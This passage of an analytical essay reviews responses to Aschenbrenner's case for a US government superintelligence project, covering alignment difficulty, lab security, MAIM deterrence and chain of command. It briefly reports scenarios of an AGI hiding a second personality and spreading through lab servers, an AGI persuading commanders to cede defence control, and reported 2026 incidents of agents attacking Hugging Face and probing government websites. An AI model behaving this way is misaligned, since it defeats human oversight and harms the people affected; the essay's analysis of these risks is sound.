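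A forecast of a government takeover can also help prevent one by giving companies a reason to behave well. Patel said that people promoting the companies' scaling policies, knowing his libertarian leanings, had pitched the policies to him as a way to avoid the kind of misuse that would lead to nationalization.

### Telling the forecast from the advocacy

A forecaster should be able to say how likely an event is and what would stop it. Aschenbrenner gave dates and likely triggers, such as the discovery of Chinese spies, but no probability in the chapter. Apart from slower progress, he said little about what might keep the government out, which is the information an opponent of The Project would have found most useful.

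Kokotajlo thought a secret project would be unsafe and unethical, but he still expected a leading laboratory to bring in the White House. Because an opponent of the outcome also expected it, Aschenbrenner's prediction is less likely to have been only a wish. His advocacy is clearest where he asked people who study American research institutions to figure out how to make The Project effective, and told those who would "get the call" that it would be their duty to serve.

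Later readers have not kept the essay's predictions separate from its proposals. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) scored the essay's political claims as forecasts while also calling them proposals and prescriptions, and found most of them unfulfilled so far, though some deadlines had not yet passed. If a government project begins, that alone won't show whether Aschenbrenner foresaw it or helped cause it. It would matter whether officials acted on the triggers he listed or started without them because they already believed they were in a race.

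## Did AI safety researchers think a government project would be safer?

Apart from the risk that someone would seize power, Aschenbrenner wanted the government in charge because he thought a single project could slow down at a dangerous moment, while competing companies would race on. The safety researchers who answered him mostly agreed that superintelligence might come soon and that building it without knowing how to control it would be a catastrophe. But they doubted his plan would prevent a catastrophe, and some thought it would help cause one.

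### How a lead could buy time

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected that billions of superintelligent agents would soon run the economy and the armed forces, and nobody had a reliable way to make such systems do what people intended. The AI companies had promised to do whatever was necessary when the time came. He didn't know whether anyone should stake every American's life on that promise, and he thought the companies had not yet shown the competence or seriousness to keep it. They were still start-ups under ordinary commercial pressure. A company that paused during the intelligence explosion would risk being overtaken, so all of them might race through it, and he expected at least some to neglect safety altogether.

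Aschenbrenner thought regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. A regulator might spend years on careful evaluations and safety standards, but he expected the situation to change every week, and he compared the task to fighting a war. In his example, measurements of a system's alignment are ambiguous, there are warning signs about the next generation, and delaying the next training run by three months would give more confidence. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and started its own intelligence explosion. Test results can't settle what to do, so someone with authority has to decide.

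A single command over the whole Western effort could decide to delay for everyone, with no domestic rival to exploit the delay. If it also kept the weights from spies, it would have a lead over China and could give up part of it, which Aschenbrenner called spending "some of our lead". If the weights had already leaked, an American company's precautions would hardly matter, because everyone would depend on the precautions of China and North Korea.

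By his own figures, how much a rival would gain during a three-month delay depends heavily on how fast it is progressing. Effective compute was growing about tenfold a year when he wrote, so a rival moving at that pace would gain a factor of about 1.8. A rival in its own intelligence explosion, making five orders of magnitude of progress a year, would gain a factor of about 18. The delay is therefore a fairly small risk until the rival automates its research, which it could do at once with stolen weights.

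Aschenbrenner admitted he wasn't confident a government project would handle these decisions competently, but he thought the alternative, leaving superintelligence to start-ups, was closer to "praying for the best" than people realized.

### When extra time would help

Mowshowitz gave his fullest reply in *The Leopold Model* (2024). He showed Aschenbrenner a draft and found their positions closer than he had realized. Aschenbrenner confirmed that he was not urging the United States to win a race at any cost. He thought a close race between countries or laboratories would almost certainly end badly. In his view, only some degree of nationalization could prevent one, and the resulting lead would provide a margin of safety. Both believed that everyone would lose if somebody built superintelligence without solving alignment, and that this would happen by default.

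But Mowshowitz thought the plan was fairly safe only in "a narrow window", where alignment is hard but can be solved in the extra months that the project's lead provides. The people in command must also be sure enough of their lead to use those months. If alignment turns out to be easy, the country will have taken other risks to gain a lead it didn't need. If alignment is too hard to solve in the extra months, everyone loses anyway.

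He put rough numbers on this, warning that he held them loosely and that they were not consistent with one another. He guessed that people would have about a 40 per cent chance of solving alignment with a large lead, great resources and several extra years, and about a 10 per cent chance with little time and no solution already in hand. Even on his own figures, the extra time would be well worth having. But the higher estimate assumes several extra years, and the delay in Aschenbrenner's example was three months.

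Aschenbrenner and Mowshowitz disagreed mainly about how hard alignment was. Aschenbrenner treated it as a hard but ordinary engineering problem, which developers could solve by giving AI systems "side constraints", rules that forbid certain kinds of behaviour. Mowshowitz gave about a 20 per cent chance that it was ordinary engineering and a 5 per cent chance that rules people could understand would be enough for a superintelligence. He thought people would have to get the solution right on the first try. Each accepted that he would change many of his conclusions if he came to agree with the other about the difficulty.

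A project would also have to choose when to pause. Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce the first system that could escape control, and Mowshowitz thought a project could probably pause only once. Pausing too early would use up its lead on studying systems that were not yet dangerous, and it might not realize it had waited too long until after the dangerous run. He guessed that if a solution existed, there was about a 60 per cent chance that finding it would require time near the end, when more capable AI could help with the research. But he would not leave all the work until the final months, and wrote that a project that had already begun should be spending money on alignment immediately.

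Aschenbrenner's plan relied on automated researchers to do much of that late work, so people would have to trust these systems before working out how to tell whether they were trustworthy. Richard Ngo, who had worked with him at OpenAI, wrote a scenario in response, which Mowshowitz summarized. In it, an AGI develops a second personality with its own aims during training and learns to hide it. The developers then have the AGI write code inside the laboratory, where it gains access to the servers and may spread everywhere before anyone understands what has happened. Moving the researchers to a guarded site would not prevent this, because the threat would come from the AGI inside the site rather than from foreign spies.

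### Keeping control afterwards

Mowshowitz expected humans to lose control unless they acted to prevent it, even if alignment were solved in the usual sense and AI systems did what their users wanted. AI systems would be more efficient than people at almost everything, and a company or army that let them make decisions would tend to beat one that waited for human approval. Users would therefore want to hand over more and more decisions, perhaps each time for a good reason.

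He was moderately hopeful about this stage. If people kept aligned superintelligences contained while asking them for advice on what to do next, he thought there was about a 75 per cent chance that things would go well. He was much less sure that the result would look like the liberal democracy Aschenbrenner wanted to preserve. He put the chance of that, given success, at 5 to 50 per cent, depending on how literally he took Aschenbrenner's statements. He had already doubted that American institutions would survive superintelligence.

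A single project might have an advantage that Mowshowitz didn't discuss. With no American competitor, officials could keep humans in charge of important decisions without losing business to a firm that didn't. Competition with China would still push them to hand those decisions to AI, and the advantage would disappear once the companies were free to sell civilian products.

### Would anyone spend the lead?

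Aschenbrenner's comparison holds only if the government would be more willing than the companies to slow down. Mowshowitz guessed that there was about an 80 per cent chance the laboratories would race if left alone, although he thought pressure from employees might stop them. But he also saw at least a 70 per cent chance that the American and Chinese governments would both act recklessly if the race looked close, and perhaps 50 per cent if the United States could wait to see what China did first. The estimates measure different things and can't be compared directly, but they suggest that he saw a much smaller difference between officials and chief executives than Aschenbrenner did.

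Mowshowitz also drew a different lesson from Covid than Aschenbrenner, who had cited the pandemic as evidence that governments eventually respond with great force. Mowshowitz pointed out that even after the American government began to take the disease seriously, it still put many other things ahead of fighting it, for example in testing and vaccine distribution. If the government reacted as late to AGI, he wrote, it might find that it was no longer in charge.

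The slowness of regulation is also a reason to begin early, since officials may not have time to write rules during a crisis. Mowshowitz had already argued that the government should be able to see inside the laboratories and intervene at once. In *The Leopold Model* he noted that preparing for The Project would presumably also mean building up the government's capacity and its knowledge of what was going on, which Aschenbrenner had not mentioned. Inspectors with a legal right to enter a laboratory and stop a training run would not have to wait for Congress during an emergency.

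But Aschenbrenner expected that nobody would fully understand the problems ahead of time, so no legislature could list every test result that should halt a training run. A law can specify who may stop the work and make sure they have the information, but somebody would still have to judge the ambiguous cases. A public official with the power to stop the work could judge them without running the project.

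### Agreement about the dates, disagreement about the race

The sharpest criticism came from people who largely shared Aschenbrenner's sense of urgency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called AGI by 2027 plausible because nobody knew how much effective compute it would take to match a human researcher, so nobody could rule it out. His colleague Rob Bensinger did not dispute the date either, but said that "an invalid argument is an invalid argument". Mowshowitz, who collected these replies, described the strategies of MIRI and Aschenbrenner as diametrically opposed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, thought much of the analysis was quite good, but considered racing China to AGI one of the worst things a person could try to achieve.

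The warmest response came from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who knew Aschenbrenner from the Superalignment team and called him a friend. Aaronson called the series one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read, and found it hard to imagine anyone in American national security reading it without panic. But in the comments under his own post, he conceded that Aschenbrenner had only "pretty weak" answers to the objection that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence. One such answer was that alignment had gone better than expected so far.

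Aaronson took the scenario seriously because he thought it plausible that AI could help malicious people destroy the world decades before it could decide to do so by itself. If so, keeping the technology away from hostile states is urgent even if the alignment problem is still far off.

The commenter jonathan objected that an AI strong enough to give China a decisive advantage would probably be out of China's control too. He also saw little point in preventing Chinese domination if an uncontrolled AGI would kill everyone a few decades later. This second point is weaker, because those decades would give people time to solve alignment. He also asked whether a nuclear arms race would have made sense if physicists had calculated that a large enough bomb would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, while smaller bombs remained useful. Another commenter, Fuzzy, thought that anyone who believed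 in such short timelines should call for a pause, since model weights are far easier to steal than nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner and these critics often started from the same forecast and reached opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz attributed part of the disagreement to decision theory. He thought Aschenbrenner mostly reasoned in the style of causal decision theory, in which an agent considers what its own action would cause and treats the other side's choice as fixed. On that reasoning, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Under functional decision theory, an agent considers what would happen if everyone who reasons as it does reached the same conclusion. Two governments that reasoned this way might both hold back, because each would expect the other to race if it did. But they would need good reason to believe that they reasoned alike, which rival governments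 rarely have.

### Central control or a pause

Some people concerned with safety wanted central control for their own reasons. Mowshowitz wrote that something like The Project was the least he would do if he were responsible for national security in Aschenbrenner's scenario. It would stop the companies from racing one another and keep the most dangerous weapons from rogue groups. It might also leave so few organizations able to build superintelligence that they could agree to stop and enforce the agreement on everyone else. He thought the best use of a government project might be to halt the work. Brundage also hoped that a merged project could slow down without losing its lead, though he wanted many countries to share the project.

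Mowshowitz doubted that the government would have real control under the arrangement Aschenbrenner expected, which Aschenbrenner had compared to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. Mowshowitz thought Boeing had been hollowed out and had betrayed its mission in a way that a real arm of the government could not have, and he asked who would feel in charge of a project built like that. Control matters for safety because a delay requires somebody who can order every team to stop. If the laboratories remained separate contractors competing for government work, they might keep racing inside the project.

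Tegmark wanted a pause. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He called the race to AGI a suicide race because he thought people were closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He wrote that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accepted that AI could take over, and differed from him only in expecting to keep control.

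Tegmark doubted that the companies' safety work supported that expectation. He wrote that most of it trained models not to say harmful things but didn't change what they would do if they could, and he compared this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He thought a company that claimed to have a secret plan must be lying, because a company with a real plan would share it so that AGI would be under control even if a competitor built it first.

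Tegmark proposed that countries promote "tool AI" instead of racing. He defined tool AI as controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals. Companies could sell any tool that met national safety standards. AGI would have to wait, like a drug without regulatory approval, until its developer could show quantitatively that it was safe. His models were the standards for jet engines, whose failure rate must be below one in a million per hour, and nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown must be below one in a million per year. He expected the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they had for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow.

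The proposal partly answers Aschenbrenner's complaint about regulation. A regulator that had to interpret new data every week would be too slow, but a rule that forbids AGI until the developer proves it safe doesn't require weekly decisions. Tegmark wanted such rules to cover development as well as sale for the most dangerous technologies. Otherwise, a company could build an AGI and keep it for its own research.

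Tegmark's argument, however, relied heavily on governments acting in their own interest. A government that agrees with him about the danger has good reason to ban AGI at home, but one that thinks it can control the system has reason to build it in secret. One commenter on his essay said the disagreement depended on whether losing control to AI was more likely, and worse, than permanent authoritarian rule. Another thought countries needed to reach an agreement rather than simply refuse to compete, but that treaties had failed badly on nuclear weapons and the climate.

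The dispute continued after 2024. Tegmark later wrote, in a post quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, that safety researchers had increasingly split into two camps, one of which wanted to race to superintelligence "safely". The person who quoted him on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed and concluded with dismay that most of the movement's money and influence was in that camp.

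### Can companies slow down alone?

Aschenbrenner wrote that competition could push all the companies to race, though he didn't claim that a company could never pause. He also wrote that Western laboratories would need to coordinate before they could use a lead to slow down. Events in 2026 provided some evidence for both claims.

In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Aschenbrenner predicted, since a company without a lead has no spare time for safety work.

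But several pauses in training followed. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic (2026) announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

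The companies announced these pauses themselves, without merging or handing control to the government, so a pause is sometimes possible despite competition. But they were reacting to dangerous behaviour their own systems had already shown, and the pauses whose length is known lasted weeks. Aschenbrenner worried about a harder decision, whether a company would give up months of progress because of an ambiguous measurement, before anything had gone wrong, while its rivals carried on.

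In July, laboratory employees called for a slowdown in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. ANI reported that, on its own, Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, and that Altman agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment. A company can let in evaluators without falling far behind, but coordinating the industry requires other companies to take part.

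Amodei's essay therefore supports Aschenbrenner's premise that the laboratories can't slow down much without coordinating, but not his conclusion that they need to merge under government command. A law that set the same limits for every company would also keep domestic rivals from overtaking one that paused, and it would leave several organizations able to check one another's systems. Neither a law nor a merger would stop a foreign rival, so a long delay would still require a large lead over China or an agreement with it.

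## How did national security analysts respond?

Much of Aschenbrenner's case rested on espionage, because the lead he wanted for safety would be of little use if China could copy the work. He reasoned that a company can hire good security engineers but can't hold off a foreign intelligence service that has made its model weights a top priority. A company has no legal power to vet its staff as an intelligence agency would, or to threaten leakers with prison, and it doesn't know how other states carry out their most advanced attacks. The government has those powers and that knowledge, so he argued that it would have to step in even if every chief executive had good intentions.

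Security analysts mostly agreed that the laboratories were easy to penetrate. They disagreed about whether a national project was the right remedy, because some thought it would provoke the attacks it was meant to prevent.

### Could a company keep its weights safe?

Brundage wanted his shared project to meet the top level of RAND's security scale, which is for systems that the most capable intelligence services would treat as priority targets. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that stopping determined states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. To reach the top level, a laboratory would have to isolate its network completely, disable most communication in the hardware, and block attacks that reconstruct what a computer is doing from traces such as its electromagnetic emissions.

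Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, investigated how far the industry was from that standard. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, they spent a year interviewing more than a hundred people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers, laboratory researchers, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with some of the operators, one of whom thought he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The site's security chief guessed that the $2 billion facility would then sit idle for six months to a year during repairs. Simple additions to the building could block the cheapest versions of the attack, but nobody had made them.

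Sabotage can also make the model weights easier to steal. If an attacker destroys the only secure site, the developer must either stop work or move it somewhere less secure.

A company could fix only some of these weaknesses. ASPEED, a Taiwanese firm, makes about 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that supervise a server and keep running when the server is switched off. Some other data centre parts come only from Chinese manufacturers. The Harrises expected that moving this production to the United States or its allies would take years, and teams studying existing data centres had provisionally concluded that engineers could not upgrade them to the highest security standard. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's forecast, because a government that took over the laboratories late, in an emergency, would inherit their insecure buildings and Chinese components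 and would not gain the security that was supposed to justify the takeover.

Governments lose secrets as well. In 2015 American officials disclosed that hackers had taken federal background-check records on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The government knows more than a company about how states attack, but its involvement would not guarantee that secrets stay safe.

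### The public evidence of theft

The Harrises wrote that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. In an earlier investigation, employees had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his company was the top Chinese AI laboratory because China was probably spying on everything it did. The employees are anonymous, and the Harrises blacked out many passages of their report, so outsiders can't check the claim.

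The Harrises could publicly cite only more modest cases. A former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. Hackers backed by the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that opened customers' cloud data, and another Chinese group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. The Harrises also linked to press coverage of a breach that OpenAI had kept from the public for about a year. None of these is a documented theft of a leading model's weights. The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, since a company might not notice one and neither the thief nor the victim would want to announce it.

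The public evidence had not become much more direct by February 2026, when the military theorist Ben Zweibelson wrote about AI and war for Marine Corps University Press. His *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026) relied on Aschenbrenner's word for the claim that most technology companies are highly vulnerable to infiltration and theft. The theft of AI trade secrets is publicly documented, but the theft of a leading model's weights remains a plausible allegation.

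One former OpenAI researcher disputed the Harrises' view that executives underestimate the danger. He guessed that they understood it and didn't care, because the government would at most punish them lightly for poor security, while slowing down to improve it could make them lose the race. If he is right, inspections and heavy penalties would help a great deal without changing who owns the companies. These measures would not be enough against the most capable intelligence services if, as RAND found, a company may be unable to stop those services alone.

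### Guarding the laboratories or running them

The need for government help with security doesn't determine who should decide what the AI is for. The US government already vets American arms manufacturers' staff, sets their rules for storing secrets and inspects their premises, while the companies keep their own managers and shareholders. AI laboratories could work the same way, with government specialists defending their networks and a legal duty to report intrusions. Aschenbrenner's claim that security alone makes The Project necessary is true only if that arrangement counts as The Project.

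The Harrises gave reasons to think that a purely protective role would not last. Every experienced operator they interviewed said defence alone would fail. A project would need its own counterintelligence team to hunt for spies and disrupt rival AI programmes, which no private company may lawfully do. Security also slows research, so somebody has to weigh the risk of a leak against a delay of several months, using classified intelligence that a company wouldn't normally see.

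Even so, the Harrises didn't want the government to manage the research. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, including some officials, thought it would do the job badly. The Harrises suggested that the Department of Energy, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, might supervise the project broadly and closely watch only security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The companies would do the technical work. Private investors would keep earning returns, because the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Public money would pay for security, control and oversight, which earn investors nothing.

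This is closer to the state running security, with the power to halt the work, than to the state commanding the whole enterprise. The Harrises acknowledged that good security limits how many people know about important decisions, and that a small group can more easily abuse its power. Kokotajlo had made the same complaint about secrecy.

### The call for a Manhattan Project and the doubts about dates

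In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, went further than the Harrises would. It recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse). The Commission wanted the executive branch to sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give those companies' orders priority over other customers' orders. This was the looser form of government project that Aschenbrenner expected, not a state laboratory. The Commission argued that the US needed to reach AGI first, but its recommendation didn't address who would command the result.

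Kannegieter had already warned in Lawfare that leaders who believe a contest for survival will end within three years can justify almost anything, citing the red scares and the domino theory that helped draw the United States into Vietnam. He thought nationalizing the laboratories or excluding foreign researchers might stifle the innovation and collaboration needed to make AI safe. With another decade, governments could do technical safety work and build trust between countries.

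His argument depends on when AGI arrives, and he disputed Aschenbrenner's dates on technical grounds. He doubted that language models could reason, that developers would find enough good training data, and that anyone would soon stop models from inventing facts. As evidence he cited the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles on which the best model scored 43 per cent in July 2024, against 84 per cent for the average person. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, announced that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5 per cent using a very large amount of computing power. High scores on puzzles don't prove that AGI is near, and his point about reliability doesn't depend on them. But models' failure on this test is no longer a reason to dismiss Aschenbrenner's dates.

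Kannegieter's objection also does not resolve who should control superintelligence. Slower development gives Congress more time to decide, but whoever gets control will be just as powerful.

Researchers at RAND avoided choosing a date for AGI. In announcing the team's talk, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, the Berkman Klein Center described AGI as plausible and worth taking seriously, but its pace as deeply uncertain. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) opened his testimony to a Senate subcommittee by asking what the government would do if a leading company announced that its next model could do the work of a million of the world's best programmers at the touch of a button.

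The five problems are decisive weapons that appear suddenly, shifts in the balance of national power, amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability between states. A crash programme to get the decisive weapon first would address the first problem and could easily make instability worse. The question also assumes that a private company has the system and that the government learns about it from an announcement. Aschenbrenner considered that situation intolerable, while Mitre asked senators to prepare for it.

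### Would a rival let the project finish?

The most influential objection to a national project concerned what China would do while the United States was building it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed Scale AI, a supplier of data to AI companies. They considered superintelligence a matter of national security and thought a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armies want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger it. But they rejected the "monopoly strategy," in which one government-led project tries to gain a permanent advantage over every other country.

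Their argument starts with China's view of the project. If the Americans lose control of a superintelligence, China may be destroyed. If they keep control, China will be at their mercy. Either outcome threatens China's survival, so it has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Satellites could easily find a huge data centre in the desert. The Commission had not proposed such a compound, but any effort on the scale that Aschenbrenner described would be hard to hide. The specialists the Harrises interviewed all agreed that the energy use alone would reveal it.

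Hendrycks and colleagues described a series of escalating responses. A rival could begin by spying on the developers' messages and devices. It could then secretly sabotage the work, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Next, it could escalate openly, first with cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then with missile strikes on the data centres, and finally with threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centre would not solve the problem, because construction would take three to five times as long and could itself be attacked.

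The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" described a standoff in which neither power tries for dominance, because each knows that the other will disable any project that comes close. It called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommended that governments tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

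This advice conflicts with Aschenbrenner's. He wanted to lock down the laboratories so that China couldn't see or interfere with the work. Under MAIM, a laboratory that foreign states can't penetrate is dangerous because they can't confirm that it is harmless or stop it if it isn't. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted to protect weights from terrorists, but better protection against terrorists makes it harder for states to spy.

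The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways. A country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but a government practising mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would have to strike beforehand, based on an estimate that a rival's software was about to become too powerful. If the intelligence explosion took months, as Aschenbrenner expected, the estimate might come too late. Sabotage would also only delay a developer, which could store a copy of its weights safely elsewhere and resume after repairing the damage. The attacking government would have to keep striking, each time risking war with a nuclear power.

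The historical precedents for MAIM are mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Countries have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker states, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but none has done so to a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A defender of MAIM could answer that waiting would be far more dangerous than it was in 1964, because a rival's superintelligence might make a state's own nuclear weapons useless.

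Critics questioned the scheme soon after it appeared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several differing views. David Abecassis of MIRI wrote about the changes MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) would need to meet the conditions for deterrence, and Michael Mazarr wrote a commentary on how to find stability in the competition for AI.

Zweibelson thought some governments might go beyond sabotage and consider a nuclear first strike justified to stop a rival before it built AGI, because they might have no way to catch up afterward. He criticized Aschenbrenner for leaving out that possibility. Since a government could act on mistaken beliefs about what a rival was about to build, exaggerated claims about AGI are dangerous even if the technology is far away. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers,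 examines whether the uncertain period before AGI carries greater risks than the period after it.

The objection also applies to private development, since a company on the verge of superintelligence would threaten China just as much. The Harrises thought sabotage was equally likely if development stayed private. They considered it quite possible that China would wait until an American company was close, steal the model, disable the company's computers and finish the work itself.

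State control would make the project's military purpose obvious, and the rival would find an announced bid for permanent superiority harder to ignore than a company's product plans. But it would also give the rival a government to negotiate with. MAIM depends on this, since a government that promises to open data centres to foreign inspectors must be able to make their owners comply. Hendrycks and colleagues rejected a national monopoly, but their alternative still requires considerable state power over the companies.

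### Does either side gain by racing?

Supporters of a race to superintelligence assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argued that if both assumptions are true, the race is likely to cause a war between great powers, a loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. They concluded that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma people usually describe.

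Invented scores make the difference clear. Suppose each country rates the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better.

| A country's choice | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 |
| Race, in a trust dilemma | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores higher whatever the other country does, so both race and each scores 1, though each would have scored 4 if both had held back. In the trust dilemma, a country does best by holding back as long as the other does too, and it races only out of fear that the other will race. If p is the probability that the other country will hold back, the expected score is 4p for holding back and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, for racing. Holding back is better when p is more than one half. Inspections that raise each side's confidence above that level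 could end the race without changing what either government wants.

The argument depends on whether a country that races alone and wins ends up better off than it would have been under mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman thought it would not, because the winner might lose control of its AI or be attacked before it finished. Aschenbrenner believed that alignment was solvable and that a large lead would make the transition safer, so he would rate winning alone more highly. He therefore expected both governments to be tempted to break a treaty. The disagreement about deterrence stems from a disagreement about how hard alignment is.

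*America's Superintelligence Project* contains the bluntest contrary evidence, though it was not written as a reply. No national security professional the Harrises had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They pointed to Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's refusal to discuss its growing nuclear arsenal. Any agreement would need technical ways to check compliance, such as tamper-proof monitoring built into AI chips, which they thought were years away. In terms of the scores, their view puts p far below one half, with no quick way to raise it.

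The Harrises' interviewees had jobs that required them to expect the worst of rivals, and Washington and Moscow distrusted each other in much the same way when they agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. The practical point about inspection is stronger, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot show what a data centre is training. The Harrises wanted a national project to help develop ways to monitor training, which would give diplomats options for easing tensions later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which cites Katzke and Futerman, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war before anyone had built superintelligence.

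Hastings-Woodhouse wanted a government project to plan for this problem itself. One division would track rivals' progress and prepare for theft, threats of attack and emergency diplomacy. The project would also need a plan for using its advantage without resorting to violence, ending other countries' sovereignty or provoking retaliation. She called this "a very fine needle to thread" and thought the project should be ready to abandon the race and turn to diplomacy if it proved impossible.

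### Who would give the orders?

Only two of the seven responses seriously discussed the danger of concentrated power, the basis for Aschenbrenner's claim that no company should control superintelligence. The Harrises devoted a chapter to the chain of command, and Katzke and Futerman listed damage to liberal democracy among the three risks of a race. Zweibelson mentioned the subject briefly. The Commission and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote mainly about competition between states, and Kannegieter mainly about timelines. Mitre's five problems don't include private control.

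The Harrises agreed with Aschenbrenner about chief executives. A researcher at one laboratory told them that the head of a leading company was a pathological liar who would probably trade away American security for a better chance of controlling superintelligence. Most of the other people they interviewed who had worked with this executive broadly agreed. The executive and the witnesses are unnamed, so the account is weak evidence for anyone else. The Harrises were more concerned about concentrated power than about one person's character. They considered it as much a problem for a national project as for a private laboratory, since a four-year political appointee in charge of the project might wield more power than any leader in history.

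In their chapter, the Harrises ask more precise questions than Aschenbrenner did about who must approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, and how the project can tell whether somebody in the chain of command is acting under threat or foreign influence. They also ask who checks the operator's instructions, because the operator of a superintelligence can type anything, while a nuclear commander chooses little beyond where to aim and whether to launch. If a system became persuasive enough to manipulate its users, the Harrises would forbid anyone to consult it alone. They want overseers to talk directly to researchers, because dozens of people told them that laboratories used their policy teams to filter what officials heard.

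The analysts left most of these questions open. They learned from nuclear specialists that presidents have sometimes delegated launch authority to commanders in the field. They cited Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*, which draws largely on his work as a nuclear planner around 1960, and suggested similar, narrowly limited delegation for urgent decisions such as responding to a cyberattack. Delegation saves time, but it also lets more people use the weapon without asking an elected official, which is the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted from a chain of command.

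Zweibelson doubted that any chain of command would hold. Nuclear weapons do only what their designers intended, he wrote, whereas AGI could change its purpose and turn on its operators. He began his article with a story in which the Supreme Court lets the government take over AI companies because their systems are weapon-like threats to civilization. Washington seizes OpenAI in 2027, and three years of extraordinary progress follow. Then the American system persuades its commanders to give it control of national defence, and within hours it and its Chinese counterpart have wrecked the technology on which both countries depend. Zweibelson offered no evidence that events would go this way, but the story illustrates how a government could have legitimate authority over an AGI system and still be unable to control it, a distinction the legitimacy argument can obscure.

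The Harrises thought that good oversight could also help the United States win allies. If countries had to choose sides, an American project with credible democratic control would attract more of them than a Chinese one, so they urged Washington to commit publicly to as much transparency as possible. Transparency would be difficult because the project's security would depend on few people knowing what it was doing. Allies would have to trust safeguards they could not inspect, unless Washington gave some of them access.

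## Does the contrast between democracy and China support the argument?

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should reach superintelligence first because he feared what a dictatorship would do with it. The danger he described there was the Chinese Communist Party, not a chief executive with too much power. The chapter gives good reasons to keep superintelligence away from dictators, but its case for a government project is weaker, because private companies in a democracy might also stay ahead of China.

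### The Gulf War as a model

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had time to dig in. Attackers normally need three to five times as many troops as entrenched defenders, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He credited coalition technology that was 20 to 30 years ahead, such as guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked in darkness and dust.

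He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion was fast. Even a nuclear arsenal would not protect the country that was behind, because the leading country's robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

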